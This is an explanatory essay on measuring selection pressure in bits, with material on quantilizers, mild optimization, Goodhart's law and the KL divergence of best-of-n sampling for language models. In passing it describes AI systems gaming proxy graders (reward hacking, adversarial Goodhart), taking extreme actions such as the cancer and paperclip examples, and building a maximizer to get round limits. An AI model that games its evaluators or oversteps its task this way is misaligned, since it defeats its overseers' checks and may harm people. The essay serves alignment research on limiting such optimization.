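# How much selection pressure does a one-in-a-million researcher represent? Quantiles, best-of-n, KL divergence and the limits of mild optimization

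## Why anyone would convert a researcher's rarity into bits

Language models learn from human writing, and under one family of proposals for using them safely, developers ask them only to produce more of it. Ordinary research would not help the developers much, so they ask for research of a quality that one researcher in a million reaches. Such research is very rare, though the request sounds modest because a one-in-a-million researcher is still a person. A model's good behaviour on common requests is weak evidence about its behaviour on rare ones, so it helps to put a number on the rarity. The usual unit is the bit of selection, and each halving of the accepted fraction adds one bit. Keeping the best half of a population takes one bit, the best quarter two, and the best millionth about twenty.

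Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) developed a proposal of this kind in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Their running example is AI alignment research, which is research on how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. They would have a model predict the most useful work that humans could produce, and they advise against having it predict the output of other AI systems, which may not be safe. They consider this the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. But they point out that a model that predicts the present can produce only what somebody in the present could plausibly write. Anyone who wants a breakthrough from it therefore has to ask for the work of a very unusual person.

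### Texts as samples from a distribution

A generative model is a probability distribution from which one can draw samples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens so far. The product of these probabilities over a whole document is the model's probability for that document. Sampling tokens one at a time from these probabilities produces commonplace documents often and brilliant ones rarely. The base distribution is the distribution before any selection. It can be a distribution over people as well as texts, which is how a phrase about researchers can become a statement about a model's output.

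Conditioning means restricting the base distribution to the cases that meet some requirement, then scaling up the surviving probabilities until they again add to one. If one document in fifty contains a proof, conditioning on "contains a proof" makes each such document fifty times likelier and all the others impossible. In symbols, for a text x that meets a requirement C,

P(x | C) = P(x) / P(C).

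Developers can condition a language model by writing a prompt, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as a way of sampling from the world in which those tokens turned up in the training data. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the continuation began by denying that any single solution existed. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title (ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a research group), the continuation claimed to present a full solution. They acknowledge that this was a prediction of a report that *claims* to solve the problem, and that they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt at solving it. A prompt can condition on things an observer could see, such as a title, a byline or an endorsement, but not directly on the research being right.

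The other method is to filter by drawing many drafts, grading them, and discarding most of them. This makes the selection easier to measure. If 20 of 1,000 drafts survive, the accepted fraction is one in fifty, which is about 5.6 bits of selection. Changing the prompt gives no such count, so it is hard to say how much selection three added words amount to.

But a filter needs a grade, and nobody can measure the true quality of a research paper directly. In practice, developers rank the drafts by a proxy score, something measurable that stands in for quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists the usual sources of these scores: human annotations, labels from other AI systems, and programs that verify answers. Each correlates with quality on the kind of work it was built and checked on. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure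 once it becomes a target. According to the survey, this happens because hard optimization moves a model's output into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. A grader trained on ordinary papers might reward a confident abstract, which may do little harm among ordinary papers. But in a large pile, one would expect the papers with the most confident abstracts to rank at the very top.

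Several different failures go under Goodhart's name, and they do not all arrive at once. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of the theoretical problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, distinguishes four and puts them in rough order of the optimization power at which they start to appear:

- Regressional: the top of a noisy ranking owes some of its position to luck.
- Causal: somebody raises the measure by a route that leaves quality where it was.
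- Extremal: a relationship that held over the normal range gives way at the far end.
- Adversarial: another agent manipulates the measure on purpose.

*Embedded Agency* adds that the adversarial form is especially hard to observe at low levels of optimization. A grader that performs well when it picks the best tenth of a batch has been tested at only 3.3 bits of selection pressure, so its performance at the 20 bits of a one-in-a-million request is still largely unknown.

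Two recent papers treat the strength of selection as a quantity and show that the size of the problem a flawed proxy causes depends on it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) models increasing optimization pressure as accepting a top fraction that shrinks toward zero. In the settings it covers, the distribution of the proxy's errors determines whether narrowing that fraction further still helps, stops helping or does harm. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies training instead of filtering. It proves that the result departs further from the ideal as the proxy's error grows and as developers relax the penalty that keeps the model near its base distribution.

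### Keeping the top tenth and choosing at random

A quantilizer applies a fixed amount of selection using a proxy score. It ranks a base distribution by that score and returns a random draw from the top fraction q. Suppose a model has drafted a thousand research plans and q is 0.1. The quantilizer keeps the hundred plans with the highest scores and picks one of them at random, rather than taking the top one. This raises each surviving plan's chance of being picked from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

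At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the entire base distribution. As q approaches zero, it concentrates all the probability on the highest-scoring options and becomes a maximizer. A request for one-in-a-million research sets q to 0.000001, which is very close to the maximizing end if judged by q alone.

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in a 2015 paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, which includes her abstract, suggests as a base distribution the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The resulting system would behave like a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer, a system that always takes the action with the highest expected score. One of the announcement's examples is a system whose goal is to reduce cancer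 rates. Giving people some other fatal illness would achieve this, and a careless score might rank that plan first, but people hardly ever propose it. Suppose that one human proposal in a million is of this kind and always scores at the top. Such proposals make up one in 100,000 of the best tenth, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which chooses at random from that tenth, will almost certainly return something else, even though the score is still wrong about the plan.

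Mild optimization means limiting how hard a system pursues its goal so that such errors in specifying the goal stay tolerable. Taylor et al. (2016), a survey of open problems in alignment, informally describes this as having a system "not try so hard". Its example of the problem is a system told to make just 1,000 paperclips, which then spends every resource it can reach on making sure that it did. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the example of a system that paints one car pink and stops. According to the entry, strong optimization stresses every weak point in a design, including the safety measures. For example, a system that minimizes a penalty on side effects to the twentieth decimal place will find whatever is wrong with the penalty.

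Setting a threshold and accepting any plan that clears it, which economists call satisficing, doesn't secure mildness, because it sets a minimum for the result but doesn't limit the effort. If the system may adopt any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a pink car, then it may adopt one with a 99.999999% chance, however extreme its methods, or build a second system that maximizes. Taylor et al. also object that the first plan a clever system considers might be the extreme one, which the threshold would let through. A quantilizer limits the effort directly, since it narrows the base distribution by a factor of 1/q and no further.

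That difference is the best reason for doing the conversion. Taylor et al. remark that nobody knew how to penalise a system for optimizing too hard, because it was not yet clear how to measure optimization. A quantilizer's definition includes such a measure, but the designer still has to choose a good value for it. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how to estimate the expected error or settle on an acceptable level of risk. Taylor et al. locate the main difficulty in the base distribution: a random draw from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task, while a random draw from the whole distribution has to be safe. If the top 1% of working scientists don't have a solution, the designer needs either a better base distribution or a smaller q. Asking for a one-in-a-million researcher means choosing a smaller q, 10,000 times smaller than the 1% in the example.

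### Twenty bits and a factor of a million

In 2015, a distribution over everything a human might do was a mathematical convenience. Large language models made it possible to at least approximate that distribution and sample from it. Adam Jermyn wrote in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model. The prompt describes a good person who wants to accomplish the task, and the developer draws about 1/q samples and keeps the one that scores best. This method doesn't require training the model to quantilize. It is less clear whether anyone could train a model to do that by itself, and one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI called this an open problem in a reply to a reader on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

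Jermyn argued that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model underneath it to the extent that it is more capable, because both changes come from moving away from the outputs that people have reason to trust. Prompting the model for an extremely capable biologist gives a biologist who might well exist, but drawing many samples and ranking them strictly can give a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or the same biologist having the best insight of a lifetime. He also thought this was a poor use of compute, since it takes a great many samples to get a few bits of selection, and a larger model trained for longer would probably do better.

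A commenter on his post disputes the comparison, arguing that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, in cases where the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. They were never meant to improve on the safety of a generative model. The commenter also expects the purely statistical trade-off between safety and filtering to matter less than the chance that the training distribution was unsafe from the start. This seems a fair correction about the purpose of quantilizers, but it is less reassuring here, because a request for one researcher in a million is hard to describe as little filtering.

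Twenty bits of selection multiplies the probability of everything that passes, good or bad, by a million, because bits are logarithms. That is not mild, even though 20 bits is only as much information as the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions. If the cancer plan contained in one proposal in a million scores highest, it is a negligible risk in the top tenth but the only choice left in the top millionth. Taylor's bound on the hidden cost of quantilizing uses the same multiplier, 1/q. The expected cost is at most ten times the base distribution's at q = 0.1, and at most a million times at q = 0.000001.

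Both figures are correct, but a developer can't tell from the arithmetic alone which one to worry about. The first step is to choose the population, because one in a million of all adults and one in a million of working scientists are very different people. A logarithm then gives the bits, and the next questions are how many samples it takes to obtain them and how far the output moves from the base distribution in the process. Real selectors make mistakes, so part of the 20 bits goes to the selector's errors instead of to research quality. Repeated selection also adds up. Choosing a researcher once takes 20 bits, and choosing again at every page or every step of a project adds more each time. The total can then be compared with the quantilizer's cost bound. That bound is only as good as the base distribution, so someone also has to examine the top millionth of a real generative model's outputs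 to find out what it contains besides excellent researchers.

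## Choosing the population and computing the bits

The phrase "one in a million" gives a fraction but leaves out the population. In symbols, keeping a fraction q of the base distribution takes

bits = log₂(1/q).

One in a million is log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.93 bits, just under 20 because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With natural logarithms, it is 13.82 nats. These figures are the same whichever population the phrase refers to.

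### One phrase, several populations

One possible population is the world's researchers. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* gives 1,486 researchers per million inhabitants for 2023. The world's population reached 8 billion that year, according to the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), so there were about 11.9 million researchers. Another possible population is everyone who has ever lived. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates 117 billion births up to 2022. The bits and nats below are calculated from these counts and are not published figures.

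| Who is wanted | Base distribution | Accepted fraction | Bits | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-in-a-million researcher | Living researchers | 1 in 1 million | 19.93 | 13.82 |
| The best living researcher | Living researchers | 1 in 11.9 million | 23.50 | 16.29 |
| A one-in-a-million researcher | Living people | 1 in 673 million | 29.33 | 20.33 |
| The best living researcher | Living people | 1 in 8 billion | 32.90 | 22.80 |
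| The best of everyone ever born | Everyone ever born | 1 in 117 billion | 36.77 | 25.49 |

About twelve living people are one-in-a-million researchers. Each represents 19.93 bits of selection from among researchers, or 29.33 bits from among all living people. The difference of 9.39 bits is the selection needed to get from the general population to researchers, since one person in 673 is a researcher.

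But somebody who says "a one-in-a-million mind" may well mean one in a million of all humans, which is a group of about 8,000 people. If all of them had gone into research, which is a generous assumption, they would make up one researcher in 1,486, or 10.54 bits. A developer whose base distribution already consists of researchers would then need about half as many bits as for one in a million, and would multiply probabilities by about 1,500 instead of a million.

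The researcher count is uncertain. The UN figure is in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. Our World in Data, which republishes the underlying UNESCO series, notes that the series includes master's and doctoral students who do research and development, and people who manage such projects. The OECD (2026), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, also counts managers and engineers, and puts researchers at 1.1% of employment in its average member country in 2024. However, *How many people in the world do research and development?* argues that UNESCO's earlier figure of 7.8 million for 2013 was surely too low, because it used data only from the G20 countries.

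None of this changes the answer much. If there are twice as many researchers as the official count, the best of them represents one more bit. Three more years of growth at the recent rate of 4.4% a year would add 0.2 bits. Even a tenfold error in the rarity changes the result by only log₂(10), or 3.32 bits. One in 100,000 is 16.61 bits, and one in ten million is 23.25.

Errors in the estimate of how many people have ever been born matter just as little. About 55 billion of PRB's 117 billion births fall before the year 1, a period for which PRB concedes that little is known about population size. Leaving them all out would lower the last row of the table by 0.92 bits. An article in Scientific American argues that 117 billion is far too small, but doubling it would only raise the row to 37.77 bits.

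The quantilizer's cost bound is less forgiving, since a tenfold error in q changes it tenfold.

Choosing a different population can easily matter more than any of these errors. The number of researchers per million inhabitants ranges from 88 in sub-Saharan Africa to 4,864 in Australia and New Zealand. Picking out a researcher therefore takes 13.5 bits in sub-Saharan Africa and 7.7 in Australia and New Zealand, before any selection for ability.

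In a field of 1,000 people, the best member is one in a thousand, or just under 10 bits, and nobody is literally one in a million. "One in a million" then has to refer to a distribution over people who *might* have worked in the field. Even a choice from all 8.2 billion people whom the Census Bureau projected for July 2026 cannot exceed 32.93 bits. A generative model has no such limit, because a developer can keep drawing samples for as long as the compute lasts.

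### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had earlier proposed the same logarithm as a general measure of how strongly something optimizes, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires an ordering of outcomes from worse to better and a measure of how much of the space of outcomes each one occupies. One adds up the share of the space that is at least as good as the outcome the optimizer reached, then takes the base-two logarithm of one over that share. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight outcomes are at least as good, so the agent has exerted log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

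Yudkowsky used a logarithm because most optimizers reach outcomes much rarer than one in a trillion. For example, randomly shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. He also described the number as a measure of how surprising the outcome would be if no optimizer had been at work.

Researchers are ordered by research quality, and their probabilities come from the base distribution. A researcher just inside the top millionth scores 19.93 bits, and anyone better scores more. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends this score from single outcomes to actions by averaging over an action's possible outcomes. For a random draw from the top fraction q, the average is log₂(1/q) + 1.44 bits, because a typical draw lies some way above the threshold. A quantilizer set to one in a million, with a perfect ranking, therefore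 scores 21.4 bits on average. The cost bound still uses the quantilizer's setting of 19.93 bits.

The usual complaint about the measure is that it depends on a prior. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines it relative to a default distribution over outcomes, such as one's beliefs about what would happen if the agent did nothing. One reader of the review pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the number of bits may have more to do with the surroundings than with the agent. This reader thought that working out the right default distribution was basically the whole problem. Another objected that the better one understands an optimizer, the less its results surprise one, so complete understanding would reduce its optimization power to zero.

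Another commenter gave a decent answer to the second complaint. The surprise is relative to the hypothesis that no optimizer is present, and learning how the optimizer works doesn't change what would have happened without it. The taco example is harder to dismiss. It raises the same problem of choosing a population, with a desert in place of the general public.

The default distribution is easier to examine for a generative model than for an agent acting in the world, because a developer can draw samples from the model. But each prompt gives a different default distribution, and a bit count for the filtering alone omits the selection due to the prompt.

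### Bits for the task and bits for quality

Yudkowsky noticed something similar in how people judge solutions. They compare a solution with what would occur to them without effort, so they give little credit to an obvious one, even if a chimpanzee would hardly ever find it. For research papers, the answer depends heavily on the starting point.

If the base distribution is random strings of letters and spaces, each character carries 4.75 bits, since there are 27 symbols. Assuming that sensible English leaves the writer roughly one bit of free choice per character, the other 3.75 bits go into making the text sensible English. Over a page of 3,000 characters, that adds up to more than 11,000 bits. The 20 bits between an ordinary researcher and a one-in-a-million researcher are very few by comparison.

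Nobody proposes to filter random letters, but a milder version of the problem arises with any broad base distribution. Suppose that one document in 1,000 in a model's training data is a research paper, that one research paper in 200 belongs to the right field, and that half of those are in English. (These shares are invented.) The bits add up as follows:

- research paper: log₂(1,000) = 9.97
- right field: log₂(200) = 7.64
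- English: log₂(2) = 1.00
- best millionth of what remains: log₂(1,000,000) = 19.93

The total is 38.54 bits, of which 18.61 specify the task and 19.93 select for quality. The addition works because each share is a share of what the previous requirement left over. In symbols,

log₂ 1/P(A and B) = log₂ 1/P(A) + log₂ 1/P(B | A).

The order in which requirements are applied doesn't affect the total number of bits, but it can affect how many are attributed to each requirement. Suppose that half of a field's papers are in English, but 90% of its best millionth are. Requiring English first uses one bit. Requiring it after selecting the best millionth uses only 0.15 bits, because 90% of those papers are already in English. The total is 20.08 bits in either case. Any statement about "the bits that went into quality" therefore needs to specify an order, and the natural one is to fix the task first.

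The two kinds of bits should be kept apart because they carry different risks. It is easy to check that a text is in English and concerns the right field, and a developer who restricts a model to ordinary papers in one field still gets the kind of paper that people have read in large numbers. The developer has to rank quality by a proxy score, so the quality bits put pressure on the score's flaws. A single total mixes the two kinds, and so does the KL divergence from the unprompted model, which equals that total when the conditioning is exact. For judging mildness, the sensible base distribution is ordinary work on the task in question, and the 19.93 bits should be counted from there.

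Some requirements look like part of the task but also select for quality. If a journal accepts one submission in twenty, requiring a paper from that journal adds 4.3 bits of selection by its editors, whose judgement has its own weaknesses. Some of the 9.39 bits that separate researchers from the general public reflect only people's choice of career, but others reflect decisions by universities and employers about whom to admit, promote and fund. Starting from working researchers means accepting those decisions as part of the base distribution.

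### Log-odds and evidence

Rarity can also be put in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If a fraction q of researchers qualify, the log-odds *against* a random one qualifying are

log₂((1 − q)/q) = log₂(1/q) + log₂(1 − q).

The last term is the whole difference between log-odds and bits of selection. At one in two it is a full bit, since picking the better half takes one bit but even odds have a logarithm of zero. At one in ten, the two figures are 3.17 and 3.32. At one in a million they differ by 0.0000014 bits, so for this purpose they are the same number. (The log-odds in favour are the same with a minus sign.)

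Log-odds are still useful, because on that scale evidence adds up. Bayes' rule in its odds form is

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For a researcher picked at random, the odds of being one in a million are 1 to 999,999. To bring them up to even odds, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of 999,999, or a million to one for practical purposes. That is 19.93 bits of evidence, and it leaves the matter at a coin toss. Being 99% sure takes another factor of 99, or 6.63 bits, for a total of 26.56.

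Very little evidence about people is that strong. Suppose a referee writes "one in a million" about every researcher who deserves it, and about one in 10,000 of those who don't. That referee is careful by most standards, and the letter has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Among a million researchers, the letter would go to the one who deserves it and to about a hundred others, so a researcher with such a letter has roughly a 1% chance of deserving it. The same calculation applies to any filter with false positives.

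A second letter from an equally careful referee would raise the odds to about 100 to 1 in favour, but only if the two referees make their mistakes independently. If both tend to overrate confident speakers, the second letter adds much less than its nominal 13.3 bits.

An outcome's rarity doesn't measure how strongly it suggests an optimizer was present. Yudkowsky wrote that his measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", and one commenter replied that this repeats the fallacy behind p-values. The measure gives the chance, without an optimizer, of an outcome *at least* as good as the one observed. Bayesian updating uses a likelihood ratio, which compares the chance of the observed outcome itself with an optimizer and without one. In the commenter's example, an optimizer is known to deliver at least 100 bits whenever it is present. Luck would match or beat a 10-bit outcome only one time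 in 1,024, yet that outcome is evidence that the optimizer is absent.

The same can happen with researchers. Suppose only one ordinary researcher in a thousand could write a certain paper, but one-in-a-million researchers hardly ever write anything so modest. The paper is impressive, but it is evidence against its author being a one-in-a-million researcher. Twenty bits of rarity are twenty bits of evidence only given further assumptions about what each group tends to produce.

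### How much better is one in a million?

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also objects that Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes. Achieving the second-best outcome of three scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Intuitively, it should score higher in the first case.

The review tries to fix this with utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is, but the fixes fail. One version calculates the share of the default expected utility, counted up from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening changes this share. Another approach, which the review takes from John Wentworth, turns utilities into a probability distribution and measures bits from that. Those bits are just units of utility, so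 doubling all the utilities doubles the bits without changing the agent's preferences.

A commenter thought there was perhaps nothing to repair, because optimization only means moving up an ordering, and the sizes of the steps matter only to an agent choosing between gambles. That seems right as a definition, but it doesn't help a developer deciding whether to apply 20 bits of selection. The developer is choosing between gambles, since each further bit adds some expected quality and some risk.

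The quality of a researcher selected with 20 bits depends on the shape of the distribution. If research ability follows a normal distribution, as IQ scores are designed to, the top millionth begins 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. That is equivalent to a score of 171 on an IQ scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

A Pareto distribution has a much longer tail, and economists often use it to model large incomes. With exponent 2, the share of cases above a value x is (m/x)², where m is the minimum. Setting this share to one in a million gives x = 1,000m. The average is 2m, so someone at this threshold produces 500 times as much as the average person.

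| Accepted fraction | Bits | Normal: standard deviations above the mean | Pareto, exponent 2: multiples of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.97 | 3.09 | 32 |
| 1 in 1 million | 19.93 | 4.75 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 29.90 | 6.00 | 32,000 |

The Pareto figures are very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 3, the one-in-a-million threshold drops to 100 times the minimum, and with 1.5 it rises to 10,000 times. In an intermediate case, if ability is normally distributed and each standard deviation multiplies output by 2.72, a researcher 4.75 standard deviations above the mean produces about 116 times the median output.

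How much selection to apply depends on which of these shapes the trait has. On the normal trait, the first ten bits cover 65% of the distance from the mean to the one-in-a-million threshold. The next ten cover the other 35% but raise the multiplier on hidden costs from a thousand to a million, so it is probably better to stop early. On the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the first ten bits reach only about 3% of the one-in-a-million level, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the later bits, where the multiplier is largest.

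Which distribution fits research depends on what we measure. Scores on reasoning tests are close to normal, partly because test makers scale them that way. Citations and major discoveries are much more concentrated in a few people. A developer who wants a breakthrough presumably cares about quantities like these, which would explain why anyone asks for a one-in-a-million researcher when one in a thousand is a much milder selection.

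## How many samples it takes, and how far the result moves from the base distribution

Jermyn's recipe is to draw about 1/q samples and keep the best one, which for a one-in-a-million researcher means drawing about a million drafts. This is only approximate, because the best of a million drafts often falls outside the top millionth. How much that matters depends on how we measure the distance between the selected drafts and ordinary ones. The effect of selection itself is easiest to see with a perfect ranker, which always places the better of two drafts higher.

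### The chance that a batch contains one

Call a draft a hit if it belongs to the top fraction q. Each draw misses with probability 1 − q, so n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For q equal to one in a million, this gives:

| Draws | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 693,000 | 50% |
| 1 million | 63.2% |
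| 3.0 million | 95% |
| 4.6 million | 99% |

A million draws contain one hit on average, but about 37% of such batches contain none and about 26% contain two or more. Each further tenfold reduction in the chance of getting no hits takes another 2.3 million draws.

A developer who can recognize a hit can stop at the first one instead of fixing n in advance. This takes a million draws on average, and fewer than 693,000 half the time. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call this procedure rewind-and-repeat. Even with a perfect ranker, the developer has to know where the top millionth begins, because comparing two drafts shows which is better but not whether either is above that threshold.

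The same formula determines how much we can conclude from a failed search. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) drew between 16,384 and 32,768 samples per problem from each model, and warns that any success rate below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, will probably look like zero. If 10,000 drafts contain nothing good enough, that is decent evidence only against success rates above three in 10,000, because a rate of three in 10,000 would produce the same result 5% of the time. It would take three million failures to show with the same confidence that a model produces such work less than once in a million draws.

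Published experiments rarely go that far. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a few dozen to a few hundred samples to predict success rates at 10,000, and notes that the leading AI companies have to make such predictions for sample counts several orders of magnitude higher.

### KL divergence for the top millionth and for the best of a million

KL divergence measures how far a selected distribution has moved from the base distribution. An output's density ratio is its probability after selection divided by its probability before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over outputs drawn from the *selected* distribution. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural, and one nat is 1.443 bits.

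Conditioning on the top fraction q is the easy case. It multiplies the probability of every accepted output by 1/q and removes the rest. The selected distribution only produces accepted outputs, so the average is over a constant:

KL = ln(1/q).

At one in a million, the KL divergence is 13.82 nats, or 19.93 bits, equal to the bits of selection. Rewind-and-repeat has the same KL divergence, because the first draft to pass a threshold is a random draw from all the drafts that would pass.

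Beirami and colleagues also found a way to estimate this KL divergence without knowing the acceptance rate. If the first acceptable draft is number M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1) nats. This gives 12.09 nats for a search that succeeds at draft 100,000 and 15.09 nats for one that succeeds at draft two million. The estimate from a single search is noisy, but the average over many searches converges on the true value.

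Best-of-n takes a short derivation. Give each draft a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base distribution that it beats. Ranks of ordinary draws are uniform, since by definition 30% of drafts rank below 0.3. The best of n drafts ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, n·uⁿ⁻¹. The base density is 1 everywhere, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the density ratio. The KL divergence is therefore

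∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln u du.

Integration by parts shows that the last integral is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

At a million draws this comes to 12.82 nats or 18.49 bits, one nat less than conditioning on the top millionth.

The missing nat arises because best-of-a-million gives a density ratio of a million only to the best possible draft, whereas conditioning gives that ratio to every accepted draft. Under best-of-a-million, the ratio falls to about 368,000 one millionth of the way down the ranking and to about 135,000 at two millionths. Its logarithm falls by one nat per millionth, and the winner lies one millionth below the top on average, so the average logarithm is one nat lower than under conditioning.

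Best-of-n matches the KL divergence of conditioning when ln n − 1 = ln(1/q), which gives n = e/q, or about 2.72 million draws. The two distributions still differ. The best of 2.72 million draws falls outside the top millionth 6.6% of the time, yet on average it lies only 0.37 millionths below the top, compared with 0.5 millionths for a random draw from the top millionth.

Best-of-n gives a better draft for the same KL divergence. Rewind-and-repeat gives a better draft for the same compute, because with a million draws on average, its draft is 0.5 millionths below the top, compared with one millionth for the best of a million. Beirami and colleagues compare the two methods and reach both conclusions.

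### Small populations and models that repeat themselves

Researchers had long reported ln n − (n − 1)/n as the KL divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes continuous ranks, so no two drafts tie. But a language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs and often repeats some of them.

In their simplest example, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and one is better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The better output's probability starts at one half and can't exceed one, so its density ratio never exceeds 2 and the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 nats, or one bit. At n = 10, the true KL divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. At a million draws, the true value is still 0.69, while the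 formula gives 12.82.

The same limit applies to people. Sampling a million times from a field of 1,000 equally likely researchers returns the best one almost every time, but that is 9.97 bits of selection rather than 18.49, because after the first few thousand draws, further draws only repeat the same people. For a uniform choice among L possibilities, the KL divergence levels off once n is around L. If the base distribution is all 11.9 million living researchers, the formula is still accurate to within 0.001 nats at a million draws. With many more draws, the KL divergence would stop at 23.50 bits, the figure for the best living researcher.

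When outputs have unequal probabilities, the KL divergence can level off and then rise again as n grows. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with five outputs, of which the best has probability one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence rises to about 1.4 nats as sampling finds the best of the four common outputs. It then stays nearly flat until n approaches 10,000, when the rare output starts to appear, and ends at 9.2 nats. A developer who stopped at 500 draws might reasonably conclude that the model could not produce a better output.

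Their proof also shows that the old formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws coincide. This is four times the expected number of coinciding pairs in the batch, so a developer can look for duplicates to check whether the formula may be off. The bound is hard to keep small at a million draws, which make half a trillion pairs. A long research paper is unlikely to repeat word for word, but short answers often do. When they tested Google's Gemma 9B model on "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value was already clearly too high at about 20 draws.

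Their better estimator uses ε, the base model's probability for the output that best-of-n returned. The estimate is

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n − 1)·ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε).

Here (1 − ε)ⁿ is the chance that n draws would never produce an output of probability ε. If the output is so rare that this chance is close to one, the first term dominates and the estimate is close to the old formula. If the output is common, the second term dominates and the estimate is close to ln(1/ε), the most that selection could achieve by making that output certain. For a million draws, the estimator gives:

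| Base probability of the returned output | Estimate in nats | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.51 | 16.61 |
| 1 in 1 million | 12.79 | 18.45 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 12.82 | 18.49 |

The estimate never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that, on average, it doesn't fall below the true value. They support this with tens of thousands of randomly generated cases but haven't proved it. The estimate can vary a lot between runs when a rare top output appears in only some of them.

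Counting only exact repeats understates the problem, because a model can also express one idea in many ways. Suppose it has 200 equally likely research ideas, and the ranker compares ideas first and wording second. A million drafts then contain no exact duplicates, so the old formula correctly gives 18.49 bits for the texts. Choosing the best of the 200 ideas accounts for only 7.64 of those bits. The other 10.85 come from selecting an exceptionally good wording of that idea, which is probably not what the developer wanted from a one-in-a-million researcher.

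*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the general principle behind this, which is that treating different outputs as the same can lower a KL divergence but cannot raise it. The old formula is exact when scores are continuous and every output has its own score, and it is an upper bound under weaker conditions.

### Picking at random, with a preference for high scores

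Best-of-n has one setting, the number of draws. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second, β. The developer draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × score). At β = 0 every draw has the same chance, which is the same as sampling from the base distribution. As β grows, the highest-scoring output is picked more often, and in the limit the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.

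Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound how far this moves the output. If scores lie between 0 and R, the KL divergence is at most

ln( n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−βR)) ).

With R = 1 and a million draws, the bound is 5.0 nats at β = 5 and 10.0 nats at β = 10. As β grows, the bound approaches ln n, or 13.82 nats, which is one nat looser than the old formula for best-of-n. The expression inside the logarithm also limits the density ratio. An output's probability rises most when it has the highest possible score and all its competitors have the lowest, and it then rises by exactly that factor. So at β = 5, soft selection from a million draws can make an output at most about 148 times more likely.

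Keeping the best of 148 draws puts the same limit on the density ratio as the soft version and needs far fewer samples. The soft version's advantage is that it approximates the tilted distribution, which multiplies each output's base probability by e^(β × score) and rescales. No other distribution with the same KL divergence from the base has a higher average score.

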